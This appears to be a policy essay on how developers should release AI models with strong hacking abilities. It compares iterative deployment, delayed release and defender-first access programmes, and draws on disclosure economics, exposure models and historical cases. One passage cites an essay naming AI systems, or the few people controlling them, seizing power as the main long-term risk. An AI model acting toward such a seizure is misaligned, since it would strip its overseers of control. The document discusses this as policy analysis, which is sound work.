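OpenAI is the best-known advocate of the continuity argument. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successively more capable models and learn from how people use each one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, it argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. OpenAI wanted people to work out collectively what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low.

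*Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI's review of the first two years of hosted access to its models, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. Anyone preparing before release may therefore build defences against the wrong threats.

In its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI gave three purposes for iterative deployment: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to let people benefit from AI. Only the second concerns preparation. OpenAI also attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in one leap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on that release, disagreed. He considered it fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). On his account,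 iterative deployment can include waits of several months.

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment. *Our principles*, which it published in April 2026, called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to that approach. In the principles, as quoted by Euronews (2026), OpenAI asked society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". In November, Altman told the DealBook Summit that the only known way to make the technology safe was to confront reality, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

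The continuity argument applies to some delays but not others. Suppose a developer finishes a slightly better model every three months. If it releases each one six months after finishing it, the public still gets a small improvement every three months, only later. A jump occurs if the developer withholds three models in a row and then releases the fourth, because the public gets a year's progress at once. A jump can also occur if a steady six-month lag suddenly closes, for instance because somebody steals and publishes the newest weights.

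*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy much like the steady lag. It says that keeping public models behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better ones, might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. But it warns that this would take discipline and cost a great deal, and that a later jump could leave society less prepared than continuous releases would have.

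The essay considers delay good for reducing misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term (roughly one to five years), and probably bad in the long term. The main risk it considers is that AI systems, or a few people who control them, will seize power, and it recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It says most people should favour public release unless they care only about human misuse over the next few weeks or months. A delay for preparation is supposed to help in that period, so the essay concedes the narrower point about near-term misuse, though it remains a serious argument about the overall effects of delay.

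Learning from successive releases also requires that society can recover from each mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, raises this objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. MIRI argues that if superintelligence might kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that instead of working it out as they go. An engineered epidemic poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

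OpenAI, the leading advocate of iterative deployment, has always allowed for exceptions. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, and in 2025 it said it might limit riskier models to trusted users. In August 2026, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders since earlier that year. In its policy blueprint, OpenAI now calls on governments to help defenders find and fix cybersecurity weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

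### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing research will help attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Different parts of an AI release help different people. For example, code mostly helps the less skilled, while weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

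They ask the same two questions about defenders, and also ask how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publication is more likely to favour defenders when they would not otherwise have known about the threat, and when a cheap, complete fix can spread quickly.

Software flaws often meet these conditions, as this comparison based on Shevlane and Dafoe's examples shows:

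| What becomes public | Is there a good fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often by automatic update |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Replacing the master-key system, which is costly | By hand, one building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes none; HIV still has no vaccine | Through mass vaccination, if a vaccine exists |
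| How to clone a voice | Not relying on voices to identify people | Through changes in everyday habits |

The last row explains Shevlane and Dafoe's main doubt about applying software norms to AI. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising each other by voice. AI often imitates human activity, so Shevlane and Dafoe expected its misuse to exploit social habits more than computer code, and an automatic update cannot fix social habits. Software that detects AI might help, but checking every call could require surveillance and flag innocent conversations. Large technology companies might also discover the relevant techniques themselves, in which case publication would teach these defenders little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more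 harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Their examples were mostly about text and speech. A model like Mythos threatens software, where fixes are easiest, so the comparison with software disclosure is better in 2026 than in 2020, though still imperfect. Someone who reports a flaw can tell the maker exactly what to repair. A developer that releases a model good at finding flaws lets everyone find many that nobody has listed yet, and can't warn the makers unless it searches their software first.

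The software norm usually includes a delay. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a set period. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI by this standard, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several. He was objecting to the length of OpenAI's delay, and his comparison presupposes that the maker should get some time.

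### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the exposure claim is that no defence matures before release, and the weak form is that defences mature faster after release than before it. OpenAI's blueprint and Kapoor and Narayanan's biological measures assume that the strong form is false. The concession in *Beware delaying public deployment* also assumes this if defenders use the time.

The weak form is more plausible, but it does not show that a developer should release immediately. In a hypothetical case with 100 vulnerable systems, defenders repair 5 a month before release and 20 a month after it, and attackers can exploit unrepaired systems only after release. If the developer releases the model now, the repairs take five months and an average of 50 systems are exposed, which gives 250 system-months of exposure. If it waits six months, defenders repair 30 systems before release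 and the other 70 in the three and a half months after it. An average of 35 systems are then exposed, which gives 122.5 system-months. The delay roughly halves the exposure even though defenders work four times as fast after release.

More generally, if *N* systems are repaired at a rate of *a* per month before release and *b* per month after it, and some are still unrepaired after a delay of *T* months, exposure is (*N* − *aT*)² / 2*b*. A longer delay reduces exposure if *a* is above zero. Under the strong claim, *a* is zero, so the delay has no effect on it. The formula omits the benefits users lose by waiting, which could still make the delay a mistake.

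The result reverses if attackers already have an equivalent model. The systems are exposed from the start, and a six-month delay only keeps defenders working at the slower rate. An average of 85 systems are exposed during those six months, which adds 510 system-months to the 122.5 that follow, for a total of 632.5, compared with 250 for immediate release. The weak claim is therefore a good reason to release quickly when attackers already have the capability, but not when a delay would keep it from them.

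A single defence that was in place before a capability became widely available, and that worked once it was, would refute the strong claim. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as mature, such as repairing 90% of the affected systems. Otherwise a supporter of the claim could dismiss any early success as incomplete.

Researchers could test the weak claim by comparing how fast similar organisations work on defences against a threat before and after a model's release. If they worked no faster afterwards, the claim would be false for that threat. Faster work would be harder to interpret, because a release brings publicity and access to the model at the same time. Researchers could separate the two by studying defenders who received the model privately. If those defenders made repairs as quickly before the release as others did afterwards, they needed access to the model but not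 its public release.

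## The view that defenders should get the model first

Defender-first access, in which selected defenders get a model before everyone else, partly satisfies both supporters and critics of delay. It delays access for most attackers, as supporters want. If the developer selects the right defenders, it also meets the critics' objection that defenders need the model to build and test some defences.

In the earlier example of 100 vulnerable systems, a six-month delay cut exposure from 250 system-months to 122.5. Suppose early access lets defenders repair 15 systems a month during the delay instead of 5. They then repair 90 before release and the last 10 within half a month after it, and exposure falls to 2.5 system-months. But if the developer gives so few defenders access that the overall repair rate rises only to 8 a month, exposure is 67.6 system-months.

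Early access is a weaker reply to the breadth and continuity arguments. A short list of partners leaves out most defenders, and the public still gets access to the model all at once when the head start ends.

### Differential access

Shaun Ee and co-authors named this strategy "differential access" in a May 2025 report. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) restates the aim as making the gap between defenders' and attackers' capabilities as wide as possible. That means both keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and helping defenders use them.

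The 2025 report offers developers three approaches, which get stricter as a model's hacking skills grow:

- **Promote access.** If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the developer makes it widely available, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** For riskier models, the developer checks who its customers are and controls what each can do. It favours defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
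- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous models, only a select few defenders get access. At the extreme, nobody but the developer and governments can use the model.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access to the model. If a developer gives no defenders access and attackers steal the model or build their own, the defenders are worse off than if the developer had released the model to everyone.

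Ee and co-authors also base the choice on how much of society relies on an organisation and whether it can handle a dangerous model securely. A large cloud provider does well on both counts. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may not be able to keep intruders out of its own accounts. For organisations like this, Ee and co-authors suggest a testing service in which a government or another trusted operator keeps the model, uses it to attack the utility's systems with permission, and tells the utility what to fix.

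They also proposed a "rapid response force" of organisations central to the software supply chain, which would use AI to find and repair flaws in their own code. They named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples, and all three joined Project Glasswing eleven months later.

### What defenders need besides the model

In June 2026, while Glasswing was running, Ee and Kraprayoon were worried that defenders would waste their head start. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China kept COVID-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and few of its vulnerable elderly people took them. When the government dropped its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed.

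Finding flaws is also easier for current AI than getting them fixed. Developers have to test a repair before releasing it, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Organisations that receive a repair then have to test it again and find a time to install it without interrupting their services.

Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. It would start with triage, or deciding whom to help first. One method is to go by reach, because a security company that adds AI to its existing product can protect thousands of customers at once. Another is to go by consequences, which favours energy, water, transport and communications. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. Engineers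 may restore a well-protected power grid within hours, but a damaged water plant could take days.

Proponents call the next task translation, which means turning a model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. A hospital can't secure its network just by running a general-purpose model on it. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital to test them in. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security companies have little reason to build products for small, poor and varied customers.

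Somebody then has to get the tools to those customers and make them work. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work inside hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which can't match the salaries banks pay. They also mention a national service programme that would train people for these jobs.

Their diagnosis is persuasive, though it rests more on analogy than on measurement. Their remedy has a timing problem. They put the open-weight lag at about eight months but say that training skilled staff could take years. A government that waits for a model like Mythos before starting a training programme will probably finish long after attackers have an equivalent model, so the programme has to exist before the head start begins.

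### Anthropic's list and OpenAI's application form

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Several had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to scan both their own software and open-source software.

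Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers would have to handle many of the reports. Partners were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised to publish its own lessons within 90 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the original group had barely covered. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before using the model.

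Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, and that it would shift its support towards checking, reporting and repairing them. This is close to Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint, although they were thinking mainly of hospitals and utilities, and Anthropic mainly of software makers.

OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Applicants would instead prove who they were, and OpenAI would judge them by objective criteria, automating more of the process over time.

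| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 50 organisations | Expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| Route in | Anthropic chose the members | Defenders applied and verified their identity |
| What members got | Claude Mythos Preview | Existing models that refused fewer security tasks; for the top tiers, GPT-5.4-Cyber |
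| What the public had | Anthropic's older, weaker models | GPT-5.4 with its normal safeguards |

The last row of the table matters most for the debate about delay. Glasswing gave its members a head start, because the public had no access to a model that strong. OpenAI's members mostly got a more permissive version of a model that was already public. Their advantage had no planned end date and would last until attackers got around the public version's safeguards or obtained a substitute.

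OpenAI was also less open with its most permissive model than the overall numbers suggest. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The model could, for example, look for weaknesses in finished software without its source code, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders.

Over the following months, the two companies' methods became more alike. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic made the newer Mythos 5 available to more defenders through security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members are moving into one of those levels.

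OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the model to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*, 2026). In November it offered the specialised GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers at first (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

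### Objections to choosing the defenders

The most obvious objection is that most defenders don't get access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 participants were at most about 0.1% of them. The risk managers' association GARP reported that Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes were concerned about access to Mythos.

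Many independent researchers search companies' software for flaws and collect a reward, or "bounty", for each valid report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that software makers credited about 7,200 such people and teams in 2024. None of them received Mythos Preview as independents. Saxe worries in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restricting models will make it harder for start-ups and researchers like these to invent better defences.

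Chinese and Russian companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and the Russian security company Kaspersky, could not join Glasswing because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Mosk finds that Glasswing's members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to companies in those countries, so the exclusion probably harmed the excluded companies. It may also have harmed people elsewhere, since many offices outside China use Lenovo computers.

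Defenders can benefit from a model they never use. If Microsoft uses the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a village school that installs the update is safer. This is a good reason to give makers of widely used software access first, although their updates don't fix flaws in the school's own website or network.

Admitting everyone would defeat the purpose, since attackers would apply too. Even honest members add risk, because somebody might break into their accounts. If each member has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use the model during the head start, the chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Better security at each member or closer monitoring by the developer would lower these chances, which is presumably why Anthropic imposed security requirements.

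Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model is dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. Opinions on Mythos Preview varied widely in April. The security company Check Point warned that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw would fall almost to zero. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on its own. But the Internet Governance Project (2026) pointed out that those tests used small, weakly defended networks and did not show whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

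Anthropic offered some evidence of its own by describing a few flaws that maintainers had already repaired, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which proves that Anthropic had the description in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is serious.

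Independent testing is a better solution, and some was done. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of writing working exploits by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with 40.7 and 38.1 for the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Those figures support Anthropic's claim that the model was well ahead, but they don't measure how much more danger a hospital is in.

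The remaining objection is that choosing who may use the model gives a developer power over who can protect themselves and who has to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), so even large public bodies depended on a private company's decision. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, raised this concern in the title of *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

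CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could help them win customers from competitors without it. OpenAI's published criteria leave less room for favouritism, although OpenAI still writes them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. If that body also chose the participants, developers would have less power, but it would face the same lobbying.

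All these objections get stronger the longer a head start lasts. A small bank that waits three weeks for a model has much less to complain about than one that waits a year.

### Why a deadline should be neither immediate nor distant

Economists have studied a similar question about software flaws. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu model a coordinator that acts in the public interest and a software maker with a flaw to repair. The coordinator decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the maker, knowing this deadline, decides when to release a patch. In their model, the best deadline is long enough for the maker to finish the patch but short enough to make it hurry.

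A made-up example shows why. Suppose a company can patch a flaw in 120 days at no extra cost, or in 30 days if it spends 40 units on overtime. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it independently cause 1 unit of harm a day. Once it is public, attackers cause 10 units a day until the company releases the patch. The company bears only a fifth of this harm, through lost sales, and its customers bear the rest.

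| When the coordinator publishes | When the company patches | Total harm | Overtime | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 30 | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| After 30 days | Day 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Never | Day 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

If the coordinator never publishes, the company works slowly, because it then bears 24 units of the harm, whereas hurrying would mean spending 40 on overtime and still bearing 6. A 30-day deadline makes the company hurry, because it would bear 186 if it took 120 days. Immediate publication also makes it hurry, but its customers are under attack for a month with no patch.

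In this example, a 90-day deadline works as well as a 30-day one because the company still prefers to pay the overtime. If the deadline is longer than about 107 days, it no longer does. The coordinator therefore has a wide range of good deadlines, but very short and very long ones are bad.

When a developer gives software makers early access to an AI model and sets a date for the public release, it gives them a deadline of the same kind. But this deadline covers thousands of flaws in many companies' products, and some flaws take far longer to fix than others. The developer also loses money while it waits, so it is not a neutral coordinator.

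AI has also weakened the conditions under which the old disclosure deadlines worked. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that private disclosure protects people only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, the software's maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers need a while to work out the flaw from the patch. Attackers work it out by comparing the software before and after the update, which used to take days or weeks and can now take hours. The paper concludes that defenders need a head start with the AI model itself, because a head start on each flaw no longer protects them well.

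### The race between a patch and an exploit

Their paper models this head start as a game with three players. A developer moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep its new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race for 48 weeks over one or more flaws. The defender has the new model from the beginning, while the attacker uses the previous one until the head start ends.

Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then install the patch gradually over about nine weeks, a figure Landolt and colleagues base on an industry average of 63 days to deal with a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from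 the patch instead of searching for it.

Finding, writing and testing can all fail, and a better AI model raises the chance of success. With a 25% chance each week, for instance, a step takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives the average time to finish. The paper's estimates for five models imply the following times for a single flaw, if both sides work on it without interruption and the attacker does not use the patch:

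| Model in use | Weeks until the defender releases a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini on both sides | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 10.2 | 11.7 |

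When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the defender. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender finishes a week and a half before the attacker, so users can begin installing the patch before the first attack.

Landolt and colleagues solve the whole game, in which each side also anticipates the other's moves. When both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency (how often the attacker exploits a flaw) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place.

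The comparison fits their results well, because the total damage hardly changes. It falls from the equivalent of 13.79 weeks of attack on a completely unprotected flaw to 13.22. Attacks come sooner and more often, but patches arrive sooner too. In this game, equal access to a better model therefore leaves the defender about as well off as before.

Landolt and colleagues blame the length of the defender's pipeline for the rise in attacks. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows the defender releasing its patch first with the two oldest models, despite having more steps. Exploit-writing has since improved proportionally more than patching. By the paper's estimates, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rose from 9% to 31%. If a future model improved patching more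 than exploitation, sharing it equally might help the defender.

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the developer's best choice is to give the defender a 24-week head start. This lowers attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to about 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides is worse because the defender can't use it either.

The real head start was shorter. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Glasswing, although some partners had started earlier and Fable 5 came with safeguards. Users in the game need about nine weeks to install a single patch that is ready on the first day.

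### How much to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate, rather than measure, how likely each model was to complete a step in a week. GPT-5.1 played all five panel members, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each member converted the results of standard tests into weekly chances of success.

The researchers checked whether errors in these estimates would change the developer's decision. They varied the estimates at random within the range of the panel's disagreement and solved the game 150 more times for each new model. Giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. This is reassuring about small errors, but the panel consisted of five roles played by one language model, which are likely to share its mistakes. The true range of uncertainty is therefore probably wider than their disagreement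 suggests.

The loss from delaying release is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a developer or its customers lose by waiting, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. That value was 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unprotected flaw. At that rate, a 24-week wait causes a loss of 1.2 and saves the defender 3.48. At 0.15 a week, the loss would be 3.6, and the developer would do better to release the model immediately than to wait that long, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile.

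The best head start also depends on the number of flaws. In the game, it is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Real software makers have hundreds of flaws to deal with but also more than one engineer, so neither figure is a useful guide to how long Anthropic should have waited.

Some of the game's simplifications probably make early access look better than it is. The game has only one defender, who always gets the model, so no defender is excluded. It also has only one developer, so no rival can release an equivalent model in week 10. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers and differences between defenders to later research.

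They also found that changes in the defender's ability to write and test patches affected the damage most, while changes in the attacker's ability to work backwards from a patch affected it least. If users installed all patches within a little over two weeks, the attacker would gain nothing from studying them. These results support Ee and Kraprayoon's advice to use a head start to work on tools for repairing software, and not only to find more flaws.

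### Who pays if the head start goes to waste

The defender in that game works on flaws whenever doing so reduces damage, but a real company also considers what the work costs and who will pay for an attack. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this with a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one to break in.

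Early access to the model gives a bank time to search for security flaws before attackers can start, but how hard it searches depends on its liability. If customers bear most of the losses from a break-in, the bank may do little even with a long head start. Making the bank pay a larger share gives it more reason to use the time.

Gans finds that making the bank pay for all of the harm can be a mistake, because the attacker responds. Stronger liability leads to more repairs, but it also makes the attacker hurry. An attacker who expects the bank to find a flaw next month has to search for it intensively now, instead of at leisure over several years.

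Suppose full liability would make the bank spend 10 more on security, and that would prevent 15 of harm if the attacker carried on as before. If the attacker's extra effort adds 8 of harm, the spending prevents only 7 on net, which is less than the 10 it costs. Society would do better to hold the bank liable for only part of the harm.

A longer head start weakens this objection to full liability, because the bank can make more of its repairs while the attacker lacks the model and can't respond by searching faster. Gans finds that full liability is best when the head start is long enough. But if the public would benefit greatly from having the model, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better overall. These results apply to a bank that starts with few flaws, which is not true of every organisation attackers might choose.

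Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the head start does not necessarily have to be longer. In Landolt and colleagues' game, by contrast, a bigger jump from one model to the next lengthens the best head start, because the attacker has an older model until the head start ends and so falls further behind.

Liability works on organisations that can spend more on security when they have a reason to. A bank can hire engineers or buy a security product. A rural hospital with two IT staff may owe just as much after an attack but be unable to do anything useful with six months' notice.

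## Do defenders act before the threat is public?

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender starts work on the first day of the head start. Supporters of the exposure claim expect real organisations to wait until the danger is public. Past security problems allow a rough test of this, because in some cases organisations had only a warning or a private report, while in others anyone could read about the threat or exploit it.

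### How publicity affects patching

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether publishing a flaw makes the software's maker fix it sooner. It used records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that reports flaws to makers privately. CERT/CC normally published a flaw 45 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch was ready.

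The researchers estimated how much disclosure changed the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment if it had not already done so. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that disclosure raised this chance by 137%. For example, a 1% daily chance would rise to 2.37%, cutting the average wait from 100 days to about 42. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed software.

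This is good evidence for the weak form of the exposure claim, but it doesn't show that immediate publication is safer. Suppose a company takes 60 days to patch a flaw that is reported privately and 31 days to patch one that is published immediately. Customers would use software with a publicly known flaw for 31 days after immediate publication, but for only 15 days if the flaw were published 45 days after a private report, even though the patch would arrive later.

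The companies that received private reports were also under some pressure, because they knew that CERT/CC would publish. The study therefore mostly compares immediate publicity with a deadline, rather than with indefinite secrecy. Companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle, which is consistent with its deadline working. But Arora and colleagues suggest the difference could also be because CERT/CC communicated better with companies and gave them a useful analysis of each flaw.

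The effect is also hard to see without statistical adjustment. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patching, possibly because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first. Adjusting for severity deals with this, but the result then depends on how well the adjustment is done.

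### Do faster patches prevent break-ins?

Patching a flaw faster does little good if publishing it causes more break-ins than the patch prevents. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that all the effort spent finding and patching flaws was worthwhile. He looked for signs that this effort had made software better, and could not rule out that the rate at which people found flaws in a given program had stayed the same. If a program has so many flaws that fixing some doesn't slow the discovery of others, removing one hardly makes an attacker's search harder.

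Rescorla explained the other half of his argument on a cryptography mailing list. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, he wrote, there is no reason to expect any break-ins from it. Attackers first have to find it themselves or learn about it from someone who discloses it. For example, attackers who found a flaw on their own might break into 500 computers before anyone noticed, while publishing it with a patch might lead to break-ins at 50 computers whose owners were slow to update. Publishing would then do less harm only if the chance of attackers finding the flaw were above 10%.

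Other members of the list disputed the assumption that this chance is low. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that how often this happens was an open question needing more study. Arnold Reinhold, in a message Rescorla quoted, objected that the argument treated all attackers alike. He thought terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting flaws for later use, in which case a researcher's silence would not protect anyone from them.

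While one company has a much better AI model than everyone else, attackers are less likely to rediscover the flaws it finds. Once they have an equivalent model, they can run it on the same code. Rescorla's argument is therefore a reason not to publicise flaws during the company's head start, but a poor reason to leave them unrepaired, because secrecy will protect the software only until attackers catch up.

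### Firesheep

In 2010, many large websites encrypted little besides their login pages. After a user logged in, the site gave the browser a cookie, a short code that identified the user, and the browser sent it unencrypted with every later request. On an open wireless network, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and use the account without knowing the password. Security researchers had been demonstrating this attack for years, and a tool for it had been public since 2007.

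On 24 October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that made the attack easy. It listed people on the same network who were using sites such as Facebook, and double-clicking a name opened that person's account. Butler wanted to embarrass the sites into encrypting everything. People downloaded Firesheep more than 100,000 times in about a day.

Several large sites extended their encryption over the next few months, but some of that work had begun earlier:

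| Service | Before Firesheep | After Firesheep |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Optional full encryption in 2008, and on by default from January 2010 | No change needed |
| Hotmail | Microsoft had announced an option for full encryption | Option available in November 2010 |
| Facebook | Already testing full encryption, according to the company | Option in January 2011; on by default for everyone by July 2013 |
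| Twitter | Encrypted pages available, but no setting to keep users on them | Setting in March 2011; on by default in February 2012 |

Google encrypted Gmail by default before attacks using copied cookies became easy. Dozens of researchers had urged it to do so in an open letter in June 2009, and it made the change in January 2010, just after disclosing that hackers in China had broken into its systems. A warning may have been enough to make Google offer encryption as an option, but Google made it the default only after a serious attack, which did not involve copied cookies.

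Firesheep probably led Facebook and Twitter to address the weakness sooner, after they had left it in place for years after researchers described it. How much sooner is unclear, because Facebook also had to respond to a mass theft of its users' passwords in Tunisia around the end of 2010, which was a reason to offer encryption even without Firesheep.

The case partly supports the incentive argument. Public knowledge of the weakness had not been enough to make the sites act quickly, and they moved faster once people with no technical skill could exploit it. Even so, Twitter took 16 months to turn on encryption by default and Facebook took 33. In the meantime, users who had not found the new setting remained exposed to a tool that anyone could download.

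### Thirty years of warning about cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It also provides digital signatures, which a phone uses to check that an update comes from the phone's manufacturer. The two main families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them.

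Nobody has built such a computer, so more than 30 years after the warning there is still no usable attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024. Defenders have known for over two years what to install.

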